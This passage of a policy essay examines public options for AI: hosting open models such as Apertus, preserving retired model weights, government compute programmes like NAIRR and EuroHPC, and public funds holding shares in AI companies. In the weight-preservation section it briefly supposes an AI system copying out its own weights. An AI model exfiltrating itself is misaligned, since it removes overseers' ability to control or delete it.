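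A company that runs its own chatbot can see where it fails and use the conversations to improve it. With an open model, those conversations are scattered among many hosts. Apertus had this problem for its first year. Its developers first received direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, when the private Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant, Lumo, according to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*.

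The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, offers free public access to Apertus using computing power from donors in several countries. Joshua Tan, the paper's lead author, is also the utility's lead maintainer, so he has a stake in the argument. The utility shows that such a service can work, but it depends on continued donations.

One objection to public hosting is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that these hosts can leave or change their terms. This is not very worrying for a popular model, because another host can load the same file. The case for public hosting is much stronger for models with few paying customers, such as one that translates Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, or one that most users abandoned ten years ago.

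Public money can also be spread too thinly. Tan and colleagues describe how European countries trained separate models for their own languages, leaving no project with enough compute to reach the frontier. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million chip-hours on four European machines, about as much as Switzerland invested in the first Apertus. Tan and colleagues call the results so far "unremarkable" compared with the leading open-weight families.

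### Keeping old models for later generations

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have welfare. The promise does not cover public access, and Anthropic says it still has to retire old models because the cost of offering models rises roughly in line with their number.

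Storing a file the size of K3.1 Pro costs less than $800 a year at a typical cloud price of $23 a terabyte a month, while renting the chips to run one copy costs about $960,000 a year. A trustee could afford to store hundreds of models and start one when somebody needed it.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, in one exception to its usual practice, still offers it to paying users of its website and to developers on request, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

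A promise to preserve model weights for as long as a company exists may not last very long. A buyer or a bankruptcy court might see little reason to keep old weights, and the public has no obvious way to enforce the promise. Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have made the commitment at all. If a released model turned out to have extremely dangerous abilities, the company might need to destroy the weights before someone stole them or an AI system copied them out. A reader suggested keeping such a model offline under maximum security for a limited period of study, then deleting it. A trust deed could include an exception like this, as long as someone other than the company decided when it applied.

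Open models have no guaranteed archive either. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other users soon uploaded it again, but a model with few users might have disappeared.

A public archive could work like a national library, which receives a copy of every book published in the country. It could store open models in several places and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that people in 2060 could check that their copy was unaltered. For closed models, it could hold encrypted copies offline and release them on agreed terms. Businesses already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for software they depend on. An outside agent holds the source code and hands it over if the supplier fails. Every extra copy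 gives thieves another target, so an archive of closed models would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

The weights file alone would not be enough to run the model, because a program has to combine the weights in exactly the right order. The download page for K3.1 Pro instructs users to use particular software packages and allow the model's own code to run. Chips also need suitable software, and TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running the model on two of its systems. If an archivist saved only the weights, people might not know how to use them, even if the copy was perfect.

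An archive should therefore also keep the code, a plain description of the model's design, and a set of test questions with the original answers. In a discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time, and another pointed out that this would cost little unless the software they depend on had become hard to install. That risk is a good reason to restart them regularly, while people who understand the software can still repair it.

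Hardware is probably the smaller problem. A model's work is mostly multiplication and addition, which any future computer can do. Programmers already run games from the 1980s on emulators, which are programs that imitate old machines. If the cost of running K3.1 Pro fell by only 10% a year, the $960,000 would shrink to about $27,000 by 2060. Historians might pay that to study the model, and a court might need to if an official had relied on its answers decades earlier.

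## Publicly owned computing and how it is shared out

Apertus and the old models in a public archive need computers to run on. Governments owned supercomputers long before chatbots existed, mostly for physics, weather forecasting and weapons research, and several now run computing programmes for AI. A public body buys or rents chips, finds a site with enough electricity, invites applications and decides who gets how many hours. After a few years, it has to find the money to buy or rent chips again.

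### Buying, renting or accepting gifts

Suppose a public body buys H100 chips for $40,000 each, including the server and network, and pays $0.40 an hour to run them. If the chips are busy 80% of the time for five years, each hour of use costs $1.54. A one-year rental contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so buying would be much cheaper if rents stayed at that level. If rents instead fell by 18% a year, as they did for the A100, five one-year contracts in a row would average $1.64 an hour, only $0.10 more than buying.

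The result also depends on how much the chips are used. If they were busy only half the time, owning them would cost $2.23 an hour, so a public body that is unsure of demand would do better to rent at first.

The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), combines publicly owned machines with donated computing time. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, says the cloud company Voltage Park donated a million hours on H100 chips. Those hours would cost about $2.75 million at September's short-term price, and 143 busy chips could supply them in a year.

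Donors can also stop giving. In January, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for applicants, listed cloud services from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "On Pause".

A government can buy a finished AI service instead of its own computers. StateScoop reported in mid-2026 that California had negotiated half-price access to Claude for its agencies. This is probably the quickest way to give officials a good model, but the state will own nothing when the contract ends. Some of California's public colleges are setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, though they still work with commercial providers (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*).

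### Electricity and location

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts. With cooling, 10,000 of these chips need roughly 15 megawatts, or about 130 million kilowatt-hours a year at full power, which is about what 12,000 American homes use. That electricity would cost about $10 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and $26 million at 20 cents.

Cheap power therefore attracts public clusters to places far from most of their users. The distance matters little for a training run that lasts weeks. The European supercomputer LUMI stands in a former paper mill in Kajaani, in northern Finland. It runs on hydropower, and its waste heat warms homes in the town. Nagar and Eaves (2025) explain in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that China has gone further by building data centres in its western provinces to serve the crowded east.

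A cheap site can still be politically difficult, because a legislature that pays for a cluster may want the jobs and prestige in its own jurisdiction, even if electricity is expensive there.

### NAIRR and CalCompute

In 2023 the task force that designed NAIRR recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress did not provide that sum. NSF instead began a pilot in January 2024, using machines that federal agencies already supported, along with contributions from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that 6,000 students had also used it.

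Nagar and Eaves estimated in 2025 that NAIRR had 3.77 exaFLOPS of computing power (3.77 billion billion operations a second), which they equated to about 5,000 H100s. At Nvidia's stated speed for its standard H100, the equivalent would be closer to 3,800. In their slides, Dahan and colleagues list about 1,360 H100-class chips among the federally supported systems, along with 472 V100s, which went on sale in 2017. The larger estimates probably include donated time and government machines for which the slides give no chip count.

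The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre with a partner in Texas. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for a national portal, training, technical support and coordination between suppliers, but not for a new fleet of chips.

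NSF describes the permanent NAIRR as a "durable public asset", but most of its funding is not secure. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) supports moving NAIRR beyond the pilot but includes only $655 million for all the agency's AI work, about a third less than in 2025. It would cut the agency's total budget by nearly 55%. Congress largely rejected a similar request the year before, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), so the cut may not happen. A Senate bill, S. 4441, would write NAIRR into law, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. That would make the programme harder to abolish, but a later Congress could still decline to fund it.

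CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has not been built. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for the cluster to run on a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium is supposed to work out the cost, the governance and the rules for choosing users, and report by 1 January 2027. Officials and legislative leaders would appoint four members from research institutions, three from trade unions, three from groups such as consumer advocates, and four technical experts.

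None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it, which it had apparently not done by the summer of 2026. In July, an outside group was raising money through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to write the report itself. In August, California's official register of reports due to the legislature showed nothing filed under the entry *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

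### Europe and Britain

The European Union's EuroHPC programme buys supercomputers jointly with member states. Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers use the machines free of charge, and companies can apply if they agree to publish their results. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

Since late 2024 EuroHPC has also been setting up "AI factories", which each combine a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and startups use it. The original plan was for 15 factories by 2026, with nine new supercomputers, and by October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19. Small companies can ask for up to 5,000 chip-hours for a first trial and up to 50,000 for a three-month project.

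In 2025 the European Commission announced a much larger scheme to build up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. It proposed a €20 billion fund for them and expected private investors to supply most of the capital. Those investors will want a return, so a gigafactory may have to sell much of its computing time at market prices. The public would then own a minority share of a cloud business rather than a machine that researchers can use for free.

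Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers apply through UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body. Money to renew such machines can be withdrawn quickly. In August 2024 a new government shelved its predecessor's plans to spend £500 million on the AI Research Resource and £800 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Less than a year later it revived the Edinburgh machine, with up to £750 million, and promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

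| Programme | Public money | Chips | Where renewal money would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35m over five years for the operations centre, besides existing machines | Roughly 4,000 to 5,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 | Yearly votes in Congress, and donors |
| CalCompute | Apparently none by mid-2026 | None | A first vote in the legislature |
| EuroHPC | About €7bn for 2021–27 | About 24,000 in JUPITER alone | The next EU budget, from 2028, and member states |
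| UK AI Research Resource | £225m for Isambard-AI | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | Government spending reviews |

All of these are small compared with the computing resources of the leading companies. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have well over a million AI chips running by the end of that year. That is at least 200 times the higher estimate for NAIRR, and many of OpenAI's chips were newer and faster than H100s. Even a completed gigafactory would have only a tenth as many chips as OpenAI.

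How much public computing is needed depends on what it is for. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would occupy an entire cluster of 10,000 chips for most of a year. Teaching takes far less. Dahan and colleagues describe a course in which 150 students each use a large chip for 20 hours on a final project. That adds up to 3,000 hours, which one chip could supply in under five months.

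### How a researcher gets time

An applicant to the NAIRR pilot writes a proposal of up to three pages, explaining the research and showing how many hours of computing time it needs. At least two reviewers judge, among other things, whether the method is feasible and the team is ready to start. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines, and can cut the hours. If a system is full, staff try to move the project to another one, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The process can take three months, and the researcher then has a year to use the time.

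These rules sensibly require researchers to make their results openly available, so people who never use the machines can benefit. The one-year limit also discourages hoarding. However, asking for evidence of experience favours people who have already had access to a large computer. NAIRR now offers newcomers smaller start-up projects of up to three months, with a decision within two weeks.

Every supplier, including companies, has a representative on the matching committee. A company could therefore see the plans of an academic who is studying its products or working on a rival one. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners.

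Winning an allocation doesn't mean that a chip is free when the researcher wants it. Most large clusters use a scheduling program to decide whose job runs next. One traditional formula, available in the widely used scheduler Slurm, gives each group a fair-share score:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the share of the machine the group is entitled to, and U is its share of recent use. A group that is entitled to 10% and has used 10% scores 0.5. If it has used 20% it scores 0.25, and if it has used nothing it scores 1. The scheduler combines this score with other factors, such as how long the job has been waiting, and runs the highest-ranked jobs first. Older use counts for less, so a group that has used more than its share gradually regains priority.

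This formula shares out a queue well, but somebody still has to choose S. A university might give every department the same share, or give more to those that helped pay for the machine. Time on the machine could also be sold. Nagar and Eaves report that China's national computing network aims to make computing a utility that researchers can pay to use. A price makes people consider whether they need an hour, but it also favours well-funded laboratories over those with better ideas.

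### Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom's research on lasting commons suggests how users might manage a cluster themselves. In 1990 she identified eight principles that successful groups of farmers, herders and fishers tended to share.

| Principle | On a shared cluster | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Staff can count the chips, and only account holders can log in | Good |
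| Rules that suit local conditions, with contributions in line with benefits | Rules can suit each machine, but most users contribute nothing to its cost | Partial |
| Users can help to change the rules | The funding agency decides, and users may advise | Poor |
| Monitoring by users, or by people accountable to them | Software records every job, but the monitors answer to the agency | Good on detection |
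| Penalties that start small and grow | Staff can lower a user's priority, then suspend the account, then ban the user | Good |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A help desk is cheap, but the agency usually judges complaints about itself | Partial |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | Users can form associations, but the state can close the cluster | Partial |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Campuses, regions and countries can each run machines and link them | Good |

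Monitoring is much easier on a cluster than in a fishery, but a log records that a job ran without recording its purpose. In 2014 NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 of publicly supported computing at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The government suspended the researcher from federal funding. An honest but pointless experiment would be harder to detect, so programmes ask for reports on results as well as measuring hours.

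Other principles rely on people expecting a long future together. In Törbel, a Swiss village that Ostrom described, a household could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and most families expected to share the pasture for generations. Researchers on a national cluster may never meet, and many leave after a year. They have little reason to protect the machine for later users or to care what others think of them.

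Because the state pays, researchers get computing time free and have good reason to ask for more, whereas Törbel's herders had to maintain the pasture they used. CENIC's *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model* describes an alternative in which institutions connect their own machines to a shared network and use one another's spare capacity. This comes closer to Ostrom's second principle, but a college with no machines, which may need the computing most, has nothing to contribute.

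Garrido-Merchán turned the principles into a classification of AI commons in June 2026. It has a row for each of five resources (data, computing, models, shared knowledge and energy) and a column for each of the eight principles. He finds that public computing programmes are strong on monitoring and legal recognition but weak on letting users make the rules, so most public clusters don't qualify as commons.

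The managers who set up and fund NAIRR's working groups also write NAIRR's allocation policy, according to the NAIRR Pilot's account of its governance. The new operations centre will have a user forum, but under current plans its members can only give feedback, not vote. Researchers have some influence as peer reviewers, judging one another's proposals under rules that the agency wrote.

The high mark for recognition is more doubtful. Ostrom's principle concerns users' right to create their own institutions, and a government can set up an agency for users without granting them that right. In 2024, Britain's researchers had a legally recognised programme but could not stop ministers from shelving its expansion.

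With more self-government, current users would probably vote themselves more computing time, and might put off saving for the next machine until their own projects had finished. A board could reserve some seats for users and others for taxpayers and somebody with a duty to later users. Garrido-Merchán also warns that a commons covering only one resource is fragile. Users who ran their own cluster would still have to buy chips from Nvidia, and if they relied on closed models, a company could withdraw those at any time.

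### Universal basic compute

On a podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of the computing that runs a future model, with no need for an allocation committee, and could use, sell or donate it, perhaps to cancer research.

Tradable shares are attractive because they let people decide for themselves what computing is used for. A resident who has no use for their share can sell it to a biologist, who no longer has to convince a panel of reviewers. A share of computing might also hold its value better than a fixed sum of money if AI took over much of today's paid work. That depends on computing staying scarce, because each hour would sell for less if chips became plentiful.

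Suppose California bought 10,000 H100s for CalCompute and divided their time equally among its 39 million residents:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 80% use ≈ 70 million hours a year

70 million hours / 39 million people ≈ 1.8 hours each

At September's short-term price, 1.8 hours would sell for about $5. A laboratory that needed a million hours would have to buy the shares of some 556,000 people, and arranging each sale could easily cost more than $5. If most residents sold, companies might use much of the public cluster, and the scheme would amount to a very small cash dividend. If the state banned sales, many hours would go unused. To give every Californian an hour a day, the state would need about two million chips, which would cost $81 billion.

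A share this small is more useful as access to a shared service than as exclusive time on a machine. A person with sole use of the 40 chips that hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would use up 1.8 chip-hours in less than three minutes. But a server can answer many people at once. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, 1.8 chip-hours would yield 12 million tokens, or about 33,000 a day for a year.

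That would cover a fair number of ordinary questions, though a reasoning model can use as much on a single hard problem. The calculation also depends on people spreading their questions evenly through the day and night. Still, a cluster far too small to give everyone useful time on a chip could give everyone modest use of a model, which is closer to the right of access Crowcroft and colleagues propose.

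### What the next users inherit

A cluster of 10,000 chips that is busy 80% of the time leaves about 17.5 million chip-hours unused each year, and nobody can store them for future generations. The state could sell the spare time and save the proceeds, but it would then be passing on money instead of computing time.

The institution can last much longer than its machines. In the mid-1980s NSF set up five supercomputer centres for university researchers. The one at Princeton closed within a few years, after NSF stopped funding it. Cornell and Pittsburgh both lost their core NSF funding in 1997, and Pittsburgh regained NSF support a few years later with a new machine. The centres in San Diego, Illinois and Pittsburgh are still open, and all three supply machines to NAIRR. They replaced their original Cray computers long ago, but kept their staff's experience, their sites and power connections,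 and their ability to win grants.

Three survivors out of five over forty years is a decent record, but a trust for later generations would want better odds. It could improve them by setting aside money for renewal at the start. For the 10,000-chip cluster, replacing the chips every five years would cost an average of $80 million a year and running them another $28 million, if prices stayed level. At a real return of 3%, a fund would need about $3.6 billion to pay those costs indefinitely, nine times the price of the first set of chips.

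## Public funds that own shares in AI companies

A public body that runs its own cluster has to pay for new chips every few years. If it owns shares in an AI company instead, the company buys the chips. Several politicians and AI companies now favour a public fund that would hold such shares. The most ambitious plan is the US Senate bill S. 4825, which would give a federal fund half of every large AI company.

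### What a share gives its owner

Suppose a company owns $10 billion of chips that last five years, and takes in $5 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. It spends $2 billion a year replacing chips and $1 billion training new models. The remaining $2 billion is profit, which it can pay out or reinvest. A public fund with a tenth of the shares has a claim on $200 million of that profit and doesn't have to decide which chips to buy. In thirty years the company may have none of its current chips or models, but the fund will still own a tenth of the company unless it has issued more shares.

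A public fund that owns a tenth of an AI company's shares doesn't own the company's property, so it can't demand a tenth of the chips or a copy of the weights. American law lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but the company can usually withhold trade secrets. Owning shares also doesn't entitle the fund to use the company's product. If the company raised its prices beyond what schools could afford, the fund might earn more while the schools lost access.

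A bankrupt company also pays its lenders, suppliers and staff before its shareholders, who usually get nothing. Shares in companies that survive often do poorly too. In 2018 the economist Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American shares going back to 1926. Fewer than half had earned more than short-term government debt while they were listed, and about 4% of companies accounted for the whole market's gain over that debt. A fund that picked one AI company today would therefore have poor odds of owning something valuable in 2060. Its odds would be much better if it held many companies and kept adding new ones.

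### Half of every large AI company

S. 4825, a U.S. Senate bill, would create an excise tax (a tax on a particular activity) that companies pay in shares instead of money. Any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI would owe it. Covered businesses include developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, AI data centres, makers of advanced robots, and makers of the chips, computers and networking equipment that AI data centres use. Nvidia, a chip maker, and OpenAI, a model developer, would each owe half their shares.

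The Treasury would adjust the 10^25 threshold each year as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the threshold would drop below 2 × 10^24 after one year. The tax could then apply to many developers of smaller models if their sales were high enough.

To pay the tax, a company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 1% would own 0.5%. The company would lose no cash, chips or staff, so its total value might not change much, but each old share would be worth about half as much. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

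AI companies that also do other business would have to separate the two within 90 days. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could not keep its AI business under the same ownership as search advertising, and the separated AI company could not share directors or joint ventures with companies outside AI. By comparison, AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, agreed to break itself up in January 1982 and took until January 1984 to do it. The split would also cut AI developers off from parent companies that now pay for their chips with profits from other businesses.

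A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One seat would go to a representative of labour and others to people with experience in fund management, AI, privacy and security. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or wrongdoing. Members could not hold AI shares, and they could not take a job with an AI company for five years after leaving.

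The commission would fall just short of a majority with half the votes, but it would probably win most contests because many ordinary shareholders never vote. Companies with special voting shares are more complicated, because the 50% rule applies to each class of shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders' holding company has a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds stock that elects most of the board. The fund would presumably receive half of each class, but the bill does not explain how to divide powers that the company designed for one holder.

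The commission would use its votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors it chose could pursue these goals even when doing so harmed the company, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The goals do not include earning a good return or protecting later generations, who would benefit only if the commission and Congress happened to leave the fund in good condition.

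The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, Senator Sanders or a colleague could reintroduce it.

### A 5% payout without selling shares

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. It could use the money for direct payments or for services such as health care, education and housing. Senator Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, a figure that does not appear in the bill. If that estimate is right, the yearly payout would be

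5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion / 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

That is about what Alaskans received in 2025. The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would have to vote for it each year. Any money Congress gave to hospitals or schools would reduce the cash payments. The amount would also vary with share prices. Alaska bases its yearly draw on average market values over five years, while the bill uses a monthly average over a single year.

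The harder problem is finding cash to distribute. Under the bill, no distribution may require the fund to sell shares, and AI companies pay very little in dividends. In 2025 Microsoft's dividend was less than 1% of its share price, Alphabet's and Meta's were lower, and Amazon paid none. Anthropic has no plans to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). If the companies in the fund paid 0.5% on average, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person.

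The commission could use its votes to demand larger dividends. However, private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to deliver $350 billion to the public. That is slightly more than the $670 billion that the four largest buyers of AI equipment planned to invest in 2026.

Anthropic's market value is far larger than the cash it has available to pay shareholders. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. A 5% dividend on that value would cost $87.5 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate, so the company could not pay such a dividend from its sales even if it had no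 expenses. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. Investors value it so highly because they expect much larger profits later.

Many companies return cash to shareholders by buying back their own shares instead of paying dividends. A fund that refused to sell would receive none of this cash, but its percentage stake would grow. Suppose a company has 200 shares and the fund owns 100. If the company buys back 20 from private shareholders, the fund owns 100 of the remaining 180, or 56%, which gives it a majority of the votes.

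The clause might forbid only payouts that force a sale, in which case the commission could still sell shares when it chose. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years. Selling $350 billion of shares a year could also lower their price, since Anthropic's record share sale in November came to only about $81 billion.

Selling shares need not hurt later generations. Norway sold its oil and bought more durable assets, and an AI fund could sell part of its shares each year to buy companies in other industries. But if the fund spent the money on cash payments, it would gradually shrink unless the remaining shares gained enough value to make up for the sales. Congress could avoid this by paying out only the fund's dividends, but the first payments would then be closer to $100 than to $1,000, and it would be much harder to persuade voters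 to support the plan.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

OpenAI published its own proposal in April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. Its Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth from AI. The fund could buy shares in both AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

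Owning shares in companies that use AI is an advantage over the Senate bill. If competition keeps pushing down the price of AI models, most of the gains may go to the banks, drug makers and shops that use them. A fund restricted to AI developers and their suppliers would miss those gains.

By early June, the White House was discussing a stake in OpenAI, but the two sides had not settled the details, according to *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026). *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that President Trump was also considering state investments in other AI companies. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks on a public ownership deal amid rising political pressure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI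 would donate a stake of 1% to 5% to start a Public Wealth Fund without using taxpayers' money, and that the company had been discussing the idea with officials for more than a year.

A stake of this size would not pay for much. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7. The donation would matter more if it set a precedent that other companies followed, or if the fund kept the shares while they grew in value. OpenAI and the White House had apparently not announced a deal by early December.

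Anthropic made a firmer commitment on 18 October, shortly before it went public. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each 50% is measured against the original baseline, a tripling in value would allow four additions, bringing the fund to 13%. The fund might give to charities or pay groups directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs to AI. It may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

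The initial 5% of its stock that Anthropic has committed to a "public benefit" fund would be worth about $88 billion at a $1.75 trillion valuation. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares will go to the "public good" once founders' and employees' pledges are included. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. These donors will choose their own causes, so most of that 20% will not go into a common fund.

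The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a public fund, so in economic terms the company is holding its own shares. Other shareholders lose value only when the fund gives shares away or sells them and spends the money. Under Delaware law, a company generally cannot vote its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund will probably have no votes. Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving. It also lets the company change its plans more easily, since a charity's assets must stay in charitable use.

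When Anthropic announced its share fund plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts warn that the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

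| Plan | Source of shares | Votes | Payout | Beneficiaries | Who may sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | New shares, until the fund holds half of each company | The seven-member commission | Up to 5% of market value a year, if Congress agrees | People in the United States | Probably the commission, but no payout may require a sale |
| OpenAI's paper | Governments and AI companies would decide | Not settled | Investment returns | Every citizen | Not settled |
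| OpenAI's reported offer | OpenAI would donate 1% to 5% | Not disclosed | Investment returns, through a Public Wealth Fund | US citizens | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, 5% at first | Probably none | No fixed rate | Charities or groups that the company chooses | The company, through its fund |

The companies have good business reasons to make these offers. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that both companies consider sharing the wealth necessary because AI may disrupt people's work. Giving up 5% voluntarily would also cost shareholders much less than losing half by law. The Senate bill cites both companies' earlier support for a wealth fund among its reasons for taking the shares.

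### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of a company earns more when the company does well, so it may become reluctant to regulate it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict over a holding of only 5%. The conflict would be far larger if the government owned half the industry. Suppose a new safety rule delayed the release of the most powerful models and cut the value of AI companies by 10%. A $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Members of Congress would have to defend the rule to voters whose payments had fallen.

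Public ownership of shares in AI companies would also complicate antitrust enforcement. Breaking up a dominant company might make AI cheaper for everyone, but it would reduce profits that the public had come to rely on.

A government can also use its power as a regulator or customer to acquire shares or to help companies it has invested in. In August 2025, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion, paid mostly with grants that Congress had already approved to encourage chip manufacturing. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters and not to take a board seat.

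Intel's board does not seem to have thought it could refuse. Papers from a shareholder lawsuit, described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), include a summary of a Commerce Department lawyer's warning to Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also include advice that the board consider how the administration could help Intel, including with customers. The prospect of help with customers gave rival chipmakers reason to worry. The full notes of the board's meetings are still sealed, so this account is incomplete.

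By December 2026, the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump had suggested adding Nvidia. No agency publishes an official list of these stakes (Ehsan 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*), whereas Norway's fund lists every company in which it owns shares. The American stakes also do not belong to a permanent fund that is required to save, so a later administration could sell the shares and spend the money.

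The United States has sold such holdings before. In 2009 the Treasury rescued the carmaker General Motors and took a stake of about 61%. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered roughly $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put in. The rescue may well have been worth the loss, because it saved jobs at the company and its suppliers. But it was an emergency measure that officials wanted to end quickly, which makes it a poor model for a fund meant to last generations.

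The usual remedy for the conflict is to separate the owner from the regulator. When Norway set up a state oil company in 1972, it also created a separate directorate to supervise the industry. The Senate bill gives the commission's members some independence, makes them publish their votes every quarter, and bars them from using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. These safeguards are better than the Intel deal's, but they do not resolve the conflict in Congress, which would both write the rules for AI companies and decide each year how much of the fund to spend. Congress could also rescue a failing company with other public money.

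Supporters can reply that ownership gives the public a way to influence companies before they cause harm. A director can ask about a dangerous model months before an outside regulator learns it exists. The commission's directors would also have explicit permission to put safety before profit, which directors of ordinary companies rarely have. This is probably the best argument for holding voting shares rather than taxing profits.

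Another clause of the bill may weaken that influence. It forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. This would rightly stop the commission from fixing prices, but it might also stop it from getting several developers to delay a dangerous kind of model together. A developer that slowed down alone could lose business to the rest. If the bill's supporters want the fund to improve safety, they should add an exception for joint safety measures.

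### Too much in one industry

Unlike Norway's fund, the American fund would hold only shares in AI companies, which tend to rise and fall together. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. A similar fall would reduce the $7 trillion fund to about $1.5 trillion and the yearly payment from $1,030 to about $230 a person.

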